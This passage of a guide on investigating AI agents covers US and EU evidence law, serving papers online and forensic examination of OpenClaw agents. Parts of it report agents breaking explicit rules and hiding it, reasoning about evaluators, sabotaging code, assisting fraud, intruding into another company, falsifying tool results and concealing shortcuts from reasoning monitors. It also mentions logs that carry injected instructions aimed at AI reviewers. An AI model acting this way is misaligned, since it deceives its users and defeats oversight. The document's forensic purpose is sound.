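| Host | Customer's name, payments, network addresses | Stored files, memory and copies of the server |
| Payment firm | Identity documents, balances, transfers | Usually nothing |
| Messaging or shopping platform | Phone number, login times, network addresses | Private messages |
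| Operator | The operator's own transcripts, instructions and contracts | A search of premises and devices |

An operator who can be found is the simplest source of records, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what service providers disclose but doesn't protect a customer's own copies. Investigators can therefore subpoena a company for transcripts on its own computers, even when they would need a warrant to get the same transcripts from its model provider. A person can sometimes refuse to produce documents because doing so would be self-incriminating, but a company can't, so somebody who runs an agent through a company gives up that defence. If the operator is likely to destroy the records, investigators should search the premises instead of serving a subpoena.

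A defrauded buyer has fewer options than the police. The buyer can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for a subpoena to identify the account holder, but the Act generally stops a provider from giving message contents to a private litigant. The New York Times and other publishers obtained millions of ChatGPT conversations in their copyright case, but they were suing OpenAI itself, and the conversations had their identifying details removed.

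### Prompts and outputs under the Stored Communications Act

Congress wrote the Act with email in mind, so its application to AI models is open to argument. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn argues that investigators need a warrant for both prompts and outputs. The paper is adapted from a guest lecture given at Harvard Law School on 31 March 2026.

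The argument starts with web browsing. For more than 20 years, US courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer receives what the visitor sends. They have also treated search terms and online form entries as "contents". A prompt is much like a search term, and the model's reply also conveys the substance of the exchange. An AI company that carries and stores these messages would then be one of the two kinds of provider that the Act covers. Pfefferkorn builds on work by Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who reached a similar conclusion from the Act's legislative history.

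The reasoning extends fairly easily to agents. The Act defines an electronic communication as, roughly, any transfer of data by wire or radio, and doesn't require a person to have composed it. An agent's call to its model should therefore count, even if no human typed or read it.

US investigators have acted as if they need a warrant. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) cited the Act when it sought a warrant directed at OpenAI in 2025, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Pfefferkorn admits that the DHS example may mean little, because the DHS agent who wrote the application could have copied the wording from an email case. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or equivalent for user content, while xAI's policy mentions a "subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which applies.

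A court could still disagree with Pfefferkorn. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of privacy lawyers thought many chatbots fell under the Act but worried about its outdated definitions. For example, one of the Act's main provisions covers contents that a company holds solely to provide storage or processing. A company that may also use conversations to train its models arguably holds them for another purpose. Defendants can't use the Act to exclude evidence that investigators obtained in breach of it, so they have to rely on the Constitution.

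### What *Chatrie* decided

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. For decades, however, courts have applied the "third-party doctrine," under which people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. If the doctrine covered everything a customer types into a chatbot, the Constitution would not require a warrant for any of it.

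The U.S. Supreme Court weakened that argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to search its location records for phones within 150 metres of the bank during a one-hour period. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. Police chose nine of them for a closer look, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

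The Court held that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search, even though the records covered only two hours and Google held them. Four justices joined Justice Kagan's opinion, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for separate reasons. Kagan reasoned that people don't share information in any normal sense "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them.

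In *Chatrie*, the Court held that this kind of request is a search, but it did not decide whether the warrant was valid or how broad such a warrant may be. It sent the question of validity back to the appeals court, which must consider whether police had probable cause and were specific enough at each of the three stages.

In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) warn lawyers against relying on *Chatrie* alone, because that case concerns people's movements. They find better support in *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court decision that police need a warrant to obtain emails from a provider. Together, the two cases support a strong argument that prompts have the same protection, but the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the question. An investigator who gets a warrant avoids that question and has evidence that is less open to challenge.

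A warrant is not especially hard to enforce against a known suspect. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that in June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. The man had argued that the records contained preparation for his defence. The judge left him free to claim legal privilege over particular items later.

### When the account holder is software

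An agent's records may contain a good deal about people, who have privacy rights even though software does not. A personal assistant's transcript could include its owner's medical appointments, emails from friends and a password. A ticket-selling agent's transcript would be mostly business messages, though it might contain buyers' addresses and card numbers.

The operator is the obvious person to object to a search. A company can object too, since it also has Fourth Amendment rights. But these rights are personal, so a defendant generally can't challenge a search of somebody else's account. A hidden operator who wants to object must therefore claim a connection to the account, which is what investigators are trying to prove. US courts generally don't let prosecutors use testimony given for this purpose as proof of guilt, but an operator who comes forward still shows investigators where to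 look.

Buyers are in a weaker position. Courts usually hold that a sender loses constitutional protection for a message once the recipient has it. A buyer probably couldn't prevent police from getting their messages from the agent's log, even if the messages included private details.

The operator may also have weaker privacy protection than someone who uses a chatbot directly. According to Perkins Coie, the panel cautioned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy when a person relies on layers of agents or outside plug-ins, because so many companies may see the data. *Chatrie* makes this argument harder to win, since the Court refused to treat using an ordinary service as consent to share. It would also be odd for a person's emails to lose protection because an agent sorted them.

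If the operator has died, there may be nobody who can raise a constitutional objection, because an estate usually can't assert a dead person's Fourth Amendment rights. The Stored Communications Act still protects the contents of the account after the customer's death, but it may also let the family obtain the records. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the representatives of a dead man's estate could consent on his behalf to Yahoo disclosing his emails. The same reasoning might help the family of the trading agent's owner get the agent's transcripts, although Yahoo's terms of service remained in dispute and another provider could raise similar objections.

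In practice, the provider is often the only party able to object before a search. It can ask a court to narrow or cancel the order, and it can warn the customer unless a judge has forbidden it. In December 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it wants AI companies to promise such warnings. This is a good rule for people, but it is risky with agents because the account's email address may belong to the agent, which could read the warning and delete files or move money before any human saw it. Investigators who suspect this should explain their concern to the judge and ask for the notice to be delayed.

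### Finding a user from known prompts

In 2025 the US government used a warrant to ask OpenAI which customer had typed a particular prompt. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several websites that distributed images of child sexual abuse. The administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies, including one prompt about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek.

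According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant identified the customer by that prompt, its approximate date of 18 April and ChatGPT's replies. It ordered OpenAI to provide the customer's name, login details, network addresses and other identifying information for that month. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025) reports that OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet. But investigators did not need it in the end. heise online's *Precedent* reports that the suspect had revealed enough in the undercover chats to be identified, including having lived in Germany for seven years.

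Lawyers disagree about how to classify this warrant. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a possible first "reverse" warrant for a chatbot, meaning one that starts with data and is used to find out whose it is. Suarez and Mieczkowski call it targeted, because the government already had a suspect and lacked only a name. Both descriptions are fair, but the legal risk depends more on how many innocent people the search could identify. Here the number was probably zero, since two customers are very unlikely to have had the same odd conversation with the same long replies.

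Civil liberties groups worry about broader versions. EFF objects to police making a company search everybody's data for leads, for example to find anyone who typed a politician's name. People ask chatbots about abortion, protests and abusive partners, and might stop if the police could get a list of who had asked. Pfefferkorn adds that a technique can spread quickly once companies start to comply. Google received its first location warrant of this kind in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It now stores location histories on users' own devices, so it no longer has them to search.

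Supporters of such searches reply that some crimes leave no other lead. In *Chatrie*, the Court accepted that location warrants can help solve otherwise difficult cases, though it noted some uncertainty about how often they work. A search can also limit what police see by returning anonymous results first. If investigators may never ask whose account contains a fraudster's messages, a hidden operator has a strong incentive to communicate only through an agent.

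Courts have begun to limit warrants for digital records. In 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that a location warrant was a "general warrant", which the Constitution forbids. In 2023 Colorado's supreme court required "scrupulous exactitude" in warrants for people's search histories, because using a search engine involves free expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski think this reasoning applies even more strongly to prompts, in which people often explain themselves at length.

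The marker searches that Chocron and colleagues propose would be easier to defend in some forms than in others. An exact code is very unlikely to match an innocent session, so a match gives good reason to suspect the account. Their meaning-based search of conversations finds the right session 96.4 per cent of the time but also matches about 150 innocent ones in 10,000. The chance that a given match is the right one is therefore

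0.964 / (0.964 + 150) ≈ 0.6 per cent

That is far too low to justify naming every matching customer. A judge could reasonably approve the first search and refuse the second, or allow the second only if the provider withheld the names until a new set of markers had narrowed the list.

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a private company, such as a messaging service, may ask a model provider to run a marker search for an abusive customer. But if the police direct the search through that company without a warrant, a court may treat it as a government search and suppress the evidence.

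### Europe's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state send orders directly to a service provider in another. Before that, they usually had to go through the authorities of the provider's country. The regulation also applies to companies based outside the EU that offer services within it, and a companion directive requires them to name an office or representative to receive orders.

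A European Preservation Order makes a provider keep data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A European Production Order makes it hand data over within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. For any crime, a prosecutor can order a provider to disclose a customer's identity. For message contents, a judge must approve the order, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A provider that doesn't comply can face a fine of up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

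The Regulation doesn't mention AI companies. It covers communications services, domain name and network address services, and other online services that let users communicate with each other or that store or process data for them. A service qualifies on the last ground only if storage is "a defining component" of it. Cloud hosts and messaging companies clearly qualify. The Regulation excludes banks and other financial services, so investigators need other powers to get payment records.

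Model providers are harder to classify. Storage is arguably a defining feature of a chatbot that keeps a customer's past conversations for later use, and of a platform that holds an agent's files and memory. But an operator who sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply is buying computation, and the provider may keep the log for a few weeks solely to detect abuse. A provider could reasonably argue that this service falls outside the Regulation, and the EU's courts will probably have to decide.

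Whether the Regulation covers a provider matters most for companies with their European base in Ireland. If it doesn't, investigators in the EU would usually turn to a European Investigation Order, but Ireland chose not to join that system when the EU created it, so they might need to make a slower request under an older treaty.

US providers may also face conflicting duties. The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits them from giving message contents directly to a foreign government unless that government has an agreement with the United States. The Regulation lets a provider raise the conflict, and a court in the country that issued the order then decides whether to uphold the order. Customer names and payment details don't create the same conflict, so European investigators may well obtain a US account holder's identity long before the transcripts.

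### Serving papers through a chat box: *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*

An investigator can get records from a provider without telling the operator, but suing the operator normally requires notifying it. The best-known American case on notifying a defendant with no address concerns Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation that ran a cryptocurrency trading service.

The company bZeroX ran the service until August 2021. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, then transferred control to the DAO, whose members voted using tokens. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) alleged that they did this to escape the law. The founders and their company settled for $250,000 in September 2022. On the same day, the CFTC sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading platform and failing to check customers' identities.

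The DAO had no office and no publicly identified officers, but its website had a help chat box and a discussion forum. The CFTC sent the court papers through the chat box and posted a notice in the forum. Soon afterwards, somebody acknowledged the lawsuit in a forum post and discussed what to do next. Judge William Orrick approved this method of service.

Four industry groups, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked the judge to reconsider. They argued that the CFTC was suing a piece of technology, and that this made no more sense than suing the internet. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) rejected that argument "at least in this specific case". The token holders controlled keys that could change the software, suspend trading and move funds, so the CFTC was suing a group of people for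 how they used those keys.

By then the CFTC had told the judge that Bean and Kistner held tokens and, at the judge's direction, had served them too. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) explains why the judge found the online notice sufficient. Members used the forum to discuss the DAO's business, the CFTC was suing the organisation rather than each member, and the DAO had clearly learned of the case.

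Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO against the CFTC's lawsuit. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explained that anyone who did might have become personally liable as a member. CoinDesk (2023) reports that the DAO blocked US users after the CFTC sued, which is further evidence that someone had read the court papers.

The court's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, the maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. It also banned further violations and ordered the removal of the website. According to the CFTC (2023), the removal order extended to web hosts and domain registrars. The order didn't seize the DAO's treasury, and there is no clear public record that anyone paid the penalty. The CFTC's most useful gain may therefore have been an order it could show to companies that could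 be identified and located.

An investigator could try the same method with an agent that has an email address or a chat window. The case for doing so would be strongest if somebody had recently logged in, changed the agent's instructions or withdrawn money, because that would suggest a person was likely to see the papers. If the operator has died, a message to the agent may not reach anyone. A reply from the agent would show that the software had processed the message, but not that a person had read it.

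Judge Orrick's reasoning relied on the token holders, whereas a single agent with no members or owner is much closer to the technology that the industry groups described. A court might then have nobody to treat as the defendant, and the claimant would do better to proceed against the agent's money or the companies that provide it with services.

### Asking the agent

An investigator can question an agent that accepts messages, and it will often answer, but it can't take a meaningful oath or be punished for lying. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on agents and the law of agency, argues that agents lack the access to their own workings that a duty of disclosure assumes. An agent that explains why it sold fake tickets may be giving a plausible account rather than the actual cause. Anthropic had this problem with its own models and withdrew strong claims it had based on Claude's account of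 an intrusion.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. An agent asked "Did your operator tell you to do this?" may say yes because the question suggests it, then say no when the question is reworded. A hidden operator could have instructed it to name an innocent person. Even an agent that answers truthfully may be a copy with none of the original's memory.

Answers are much more useful when investigators can check them. Suppose the agent gives a wallet address, and payment records show that the buyer's money went there. The records are then the evidence, and the agent's answer was only a lead. An answer containing a detail that only the fraudster could have known would also help show that investigators had found the right agent.

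Investigators should save the full exchange, including their own questions, and ask the important ones several times in different words. Chatting with a public sales agent is much like an undercover conversation, but tricking it into opening its operator's private files looks more like a search. Police should get a warrant before trying this, and a private investigator who tries it could be breaking computer-crime law.

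### Official demands in 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion has given US authorities a chance to use these powers on a known operator. In August, a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency and a pause in the tests that had led to the attack until the company could show it could run them safely. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer protection laws, including Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and wants all potentially relevant documents and data.

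Alabama's subpoena could reach matters that OpenAI excluded from the outside researchers' inquiry, such as the quality of its safeguards and why it continued testing after the alerts in June. The agents were OpenAI's own, so their transcripts are company records rather than a customer's private messages, and Alabama shouldn't need a warrant for them. OpenAI could still argue that the subpoena is too broad or that consumer law doesn't cover an attack on another company.

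The Federal Trade Commission has gone further. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Testimony matters because company records may not explain why managers accepted a risk. In Britain, the Information Commission, which enforces data protection law, can follow up informal enquiries with an information notice and fine a company that fails to comply.

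On 2 June, before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including through agents. The order creates no new criminal enforcement powers and cites existing laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the directive as a continuing task with no deadline.

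The order doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that a company could be liable for recklessness if it switched off a model's safeguards and left it with internet access. They rely on a provision of the main hacking statute that applies when someone "recklessly causes damage". But that provision also requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation, so recklessness about the damage would not be enough.

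They also cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further instructions. His conviction would be a good precedent against somebody who releases an agent to break into other people's machines. It is weaker against a company that told its agents to stay inside a test, where prosecutors would need evidence of what the staff expected to happen. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks they considered and who approved each reduction in safeguards, and those records would be among the first things to request.

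## Examining an agent's records and software

An investigator may get a copy of the data on the computer an agent ran on, either through a warrant or from a cooperative operator. An examiner then has to work out from the files what the agent did and why. Examiners have decades of experience with email programs and web browsers but very little with agents. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, the popular open-source program OpenClaw.

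A user installs OpenClaw on a computer or rented server and sends it instructions through apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. OpenClaw passes the instructions to a model, often one hosted by an outside provider, and acts on the model's output by running commands, sending emails or controlling a browser. It can also run scheduled tasks while the user is asleep.

### How the study found the traces

Gruber and Hilgert installed a February 2026 version of the program on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose disk they could copy at any time. They copied the disk before and after performing a single action, then compared the copies to see which files had appeared, changed, moved or disappeared. They also read the program's source code and checked the recovered contents against what they had typed.

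Examiners can use the resulting list of file locations on other OpenClaw installations. But the list covers only the core functions of one version on one operating system, and parts of it may already be out of date because OpenClaw changes quickly. The researchers did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, or test how long the traces last.

Their categories of evidence should stay useful longer than the file locations. The categories also fit the AI-related traces that earlier studies found in ChatGPT's phone app and in AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. The AutoGen study recovered no reasoning text or structured records of tool calls, partly because its investigators had not thought to look for them.

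### Five phases of an examination

| Phase | What the examiner wants to know | Main traces in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Characterise the agent | Which model it used, and what it could do | Settings and their backups, files describing its persona and skills, scheduled tasks |
| Reconstruct its knowledge | What information it had at the time | Long-term memory file, daily memory logs, profile of the user |
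| Trace its interactions | Who communicated with it, and what they could see | Messages in session transcripts, channel settings, received files |
| Reconstruct its actions | What it did, and when | Tool calls and results in transcripts, history of scheduled runs, runtime logs |
| Attribute each action | Who or what caused it | All of the above, read together |

The examiner recovers evidence in the first four phases and interprets it in the fifth. The session transcripts matter most because they combine messages, reasoning text, tool calls and results. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so the examiner may still find it. Dated backups of the settings can show what the agent was allowed to do on the day of an incident.

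Other traces disappear quickly. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, usually when the program starts, so restarting the agent to examine it may destroy them. On some Linux systems, the logs are also lost when the machine is switched off. They are worth saving first because a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has edited the transcript. If the agent runs on a rented server, the hosting company can often copy the disk without stopping the server.

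The copied files will probably include working passwords and keys. An examiner should not use them to open the agent's email or wallet without checking that the warrant or consent covers those accounts too.

### Tracing an unexplained payment

Imagine that the dental practice in the glove example also uses OpenClaw for office work. Its bank statement for 9 November shows a card payment of £1,140 to the company that supplies its booking software. The manager thought the software cost £100 a month and does not recognise the payment. The examiner works backwards:

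1. A transcript contains a tool call at 03:00 that bought a one-year plan. The result carries the same call number and an order number, which the supplier confirms. The call belongs to a scheduled run, and nobody had sent the agent a message that night.
2. In the reasoning trace just before the call, the agent noted that the subscription was about to lapse and that the manager preferred annual plans.
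3. The agent had read its long-term memory file earlier in the run, so the transcript preserves the file's contents at that moment. They include the line "Manager prefers annual plans". An older transcript shows that the agent added this line on 20 October, after reading a page on which the supplier advertised annual discounts. The manager had never mentioned a preference.
4. The name of the run's history file contains the number of a scheduled task. The task's definition tells the agent to check subscriptions every night at 03:00 and renew any that are about to lapse.
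5. The agent created the task on 14 October, seconds after a Telegram message from the manager's account: "Don't let any subscriptions lapse while I'm away." The message's header includes the sender's Telegram number.

The manager therefore ordered the renewal, but the agent chose a year instead of a month. It relied on a preference it had apparently taken from an advertisement.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. An examiner who stopped at the memory file would report that the manager preferred annual plans. If no transcript contained the call that added the line, a person might have typed it into the file. Transcripts don't capture edits made outside the agent's tools, so the examiner would have to check when the file changed and who was logged in. The Telegram number has a similar weakness, since it identifies only an account, and somebody else may have been using the phone.

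### A person's order or the agent's choice

Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those a user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent initiated, and those whose origin the evidence does not establish. The renewal belongs in the first group and the choice of an annual plan in the second.

When OpenClaw delegates work to a temporary subagent, the main agent writes the instructions, but the subagent's transcript labels them as coming from the user. An examiner has to trace them back to the main agent's transcript to see whether a person asked for the work. A person's order may also be outside the conversation, in the persona files or a list of periodic duties, for example. The person who gave the order may not be the agent's owner. Gruber and Hilgert cite laboratory experiments in which OpenClaw agents obeyed people who did not own them.

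An agent may also act against its orders. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, based on an official Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning text, the agent acknowledged an explicit rule and a permitted alternative, then broke the rule and hid this from the user. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. A defendant who blames the agent may therefore be telling the truth. But an operator could also write a rule for show and contradict it in another file, so the examiner needs everything the agent read, not just its main instructions.

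The distinction matters most where a prosecutor has to prove intent. A message ordering the agent to sell fake tickets is direct evidence of intent. If the agent came up with the fraud, the prosecutor would need evidence that the operator knew about it and let it continue. The full transcript doesn't prove that the operator knew, because the operator may have seen only part of it. With Gemini models, for example, OpenClaw sends the operator the final answer but not the reasoning or the details of tool calls.

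Negligence does not require intent, so an operator can be liable for a choice that the agent made. The usual test is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and guarded against it. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the manager could have approved each payment in two minutes, at a cost of about £1, and would have caught any mistake. If 4 of the agent's last 400 payments were wrong, and the average loss was £500, the expected loss was 0.01 × £500, or £5 per payment. On those figures, the practice should have required approval.

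Courts rarely apply the formula so literally, but the examiner can supply much of the evidence they need. The transcripts show how often the agent had made mistakes and whether anyone told the manager. OpenClaw can hold risky commands until a person approves them, and the settings backups may show when somebody turned this feature off.

### What makes agents harder to examine

An ordinary program given the same input in the same state normally does the same thing, so an examiner can test a theory by repeating the action. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control but could not make the AI agent OpenClaw behave the same way each time. When they asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited its list of periodic duties. An examiner who found no scheduled task could wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for a reminder.

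They identify three sources of this variation. The model chooses its words partly at random, the material that OpenClaw assembles for it differs slightly between runs, and outside services give different answers at different times. Across their runs, the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes to itself varied, while settings files, stored credentials and folder layouts stayed the same.

The model may also have changed since the incident. OpenClaw records which model each session used and any change of model during the session, but the examiner should still ask the provider exactly which version answered the calls in question and whether that version still exists.

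An agent may also rewrite its memory files many times between an incident and the examination, and OpenClaw does not store the full text it sent to the model at each step. The examiner can partly rebuild an old version of a memory file from the recorded calls that read or edited it. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces earlier conversation with a summary. The transcript marks where this happened, which matters if a limit such as "never spend more than £200" was in the original conversation but not in the summary.

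If two copies of an agent share a memory folder, one may write a false note and the other may act on it, for example by making a payment. The file's timestamp shows when it last changed but not which copy changed it, and if both copies saved the file within seconds, one version may have overwritten the other. The examiner therefore needs the transcripts of every copy that could write to the folder, including copies running on other servers. If investigators seize only the machine that made the payment, they may not be able to tell where the note came from.

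### What a re-run can establish

In a re-run, the examiner starts a copy of the agent from the reconstructed state and puts it in the same situation again. The examiner disconnects the copy from real banks and shops and supplies the tool results recorded in the transcript. If the copy makes a tool call that the original did not, there is no recorded result and the examiner has to invent a plausible one.

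One re-run shows very little, but many can show how likely an action was. Suppose the examiner runs the renewal 100 times with the line about annual plans in memory, and the agent buys an annual plan 70 times. With the line removed, it does so 5 times in 100. If p₁ is the rate with the line and p₀ the rate without it, the chance that the line was necessary for the original purchase is at least

1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 0.05/0.70 ≈ 93 per cent

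Civil courts usually ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, so this would be useful evidence. But if the same percentages came from only 20 runs of each kind, sampling error could bring the result below 50 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the model and the rest of its context match those on the night of the payment. A re-run can neither confirm this nor show who sent the message in October. The agent may also behave differently if it detects a test. The Gemini agent that broke its rule also reasoned about what evaluators could observe.

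Failure to reproduce an action is weak evidence that the agent did not do it. If 20 re-runs produce no annual purchase, the true rate of such purchases could still be as high as 14 per cent, by the same formula that auditors use for samples with no errors. A bank record of the payment should outweigh any number of re-runs in which the agent did not make the purchase.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

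OpenClaw stores only the reasoning traces that the model provider sends. The providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries of the reasoning, along with an encrypted version that the examiner can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative and comprehensive, but they also point to evaluations in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

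Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

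An examiner who relied on the reasoning text would have drawn the wrong conclusion from this run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 89 at the start and 80 at the end, so shortcuts would have seemed to decline while they were becoming more common.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model, so a court could not apply the 36.4 per cent figure as an error rate for another agent. The result still shows that the absence of an improper aim from a reasoning trace is poor evidence that the model had none. An operator who trains a downloaded model could produce the same effect deliberately.

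A trace is more useful when it mentions something specific that the examiner can check. In the booking software case, the reasoning led the examiner to the memory file, and the older transcript showed where the preference came from. If the preference had not been in the memory file, the stated reason would have been unsupported. The recorded actions also need checking, because an agent can falsify tool results in its transcript, as the OpenAI agents did.

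### Using AI to read the logs

An agent that works for a month can produce more text than a team of people could read in a year, so examiners may need AI to read it, as investigators did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Ordinary software can do some of this work. Gruber and Hilgert published a program that extracts OpenClaw's records and matches them to one another, and it gives the same result each time it is run on the same records. AI is more useful for judgements, such as whether a message sounds like an instruction to deceive a customer.

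The examiner has to measure what the AI missed as well as what it got wrong. Suppose it reads a million log entries and marks 2,000 as relevant. A person checks 200 of these and agrees with 170, which suggests that about 1,700 of the 2,000 are correct. The person then reads 1,000 of the unmarked entries and finds only two relevant ones. That sounds excellent, but two in 1,000 across 998,000 unmarked entries is about 2,000 missed entries. The AI would have found fewer than half of the relevant ones:

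1,700 / (1,700 + 1,996) ≈ 46 per cent

The estimate is also based on only two missed entries, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 7,200. The examiner would need a larger sample before telling a court that the search was thorough.

The logs may also contain text meant to mislead an AI reviewing them, such as an instruction to ignore a particular wallet. The reviewing AI should therefore be unable to change the evidence or contact anyone. It should also give the location of each entry it relies on, so that a person can open the original.

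### Getting the records into court

A US court first asks whether a record is authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it claims. The standard is low, and an examiner could meet it for a transcript by explaining how OpenClaw saves tool calls and showing that the copy matches the original disk. An authentic transcript can still contain false statements. This matters more for text the model wrote, such as its explanation for a payment, than for entries that conventional code recorded, such as the payment's submission at 03:00.

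According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee that drafts federal evidence rules thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, such as this explanation. Hearsay is roughly a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. The remedy for it is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine software.

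The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending the hearsay rule to AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains that no rule now squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin's proposal would still admit some AI statements. For example, the agent's line about annual plans could be evidence of what the agent acted on, but not of what the manager preferred. The manager's Telegram message is easier to admit, because US rules generally allow a party's own words as evidence against that party.

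The committee has proposed a different solution, Rule 707. It would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert opinion. The rule would probably cover an AI classifier's labels for agents' motives, like those in the OpenAI inquiry, but not a plain record of a payment. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show that the method was reliable. Under the draft's notes, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. If nobody can fully explain the method, the notes allow a party to support it with tests showing a low error rate, so an examiner who has measured what the AI missed would be better prepared.

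Examiners can't count on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 taking effect soon. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the judiciary's senior rules committee sent it back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario, Canada, is also working on civil procedure rules for AI-generated evidence and deepfakes (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

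A defendant may instead argue that AI fabricated the transcript itself. The US committee has also drafted a rule for this, which covers text as well as images and video, but is holding it back because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported dealing with a suspected deepfake. Under the draft, a defendant would need evidence of fabrication, not just an allegation, to force an inquiry. The other side would then have to show that the transcript was more likely than not authentic. Matching bank records would help, as would a hash of the log that an outside witness had signed before the dispute began.

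## Following and freezing an agent's money: lessons from cryptocurrency

An examiner with an agent's files can see what it tried to pay and why, but an investigator may be able to follow the money without them, because banks, payment firms and public ledgers keep records that the operator can't edit. Some banks and payment firms can also freeze the money before anyone knows whose agent it is.

### How agents hold and spend money

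A person can give an agent a card number or the login to a bank account. The bank's records then show the person's name, but may not distinguish the agent's purchases from the person's own. An agent can also have a wallet at a company, such as a cryptocurrency exchange, that holds the money and carries out the agent's instructions.

In a third arrangement, the agent's own software holds the private key to an address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can create an address without giving a name, and whoever has the key can spend the money there. The money may be bitcoin, which no company issues, or a stablecoin, a token its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The large stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens at any address.

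| Where the money is | Who can identify the payer | Who can stop a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card or bank account lent by a person | The bank | The bank, which can often reverse a card payment afterwards |
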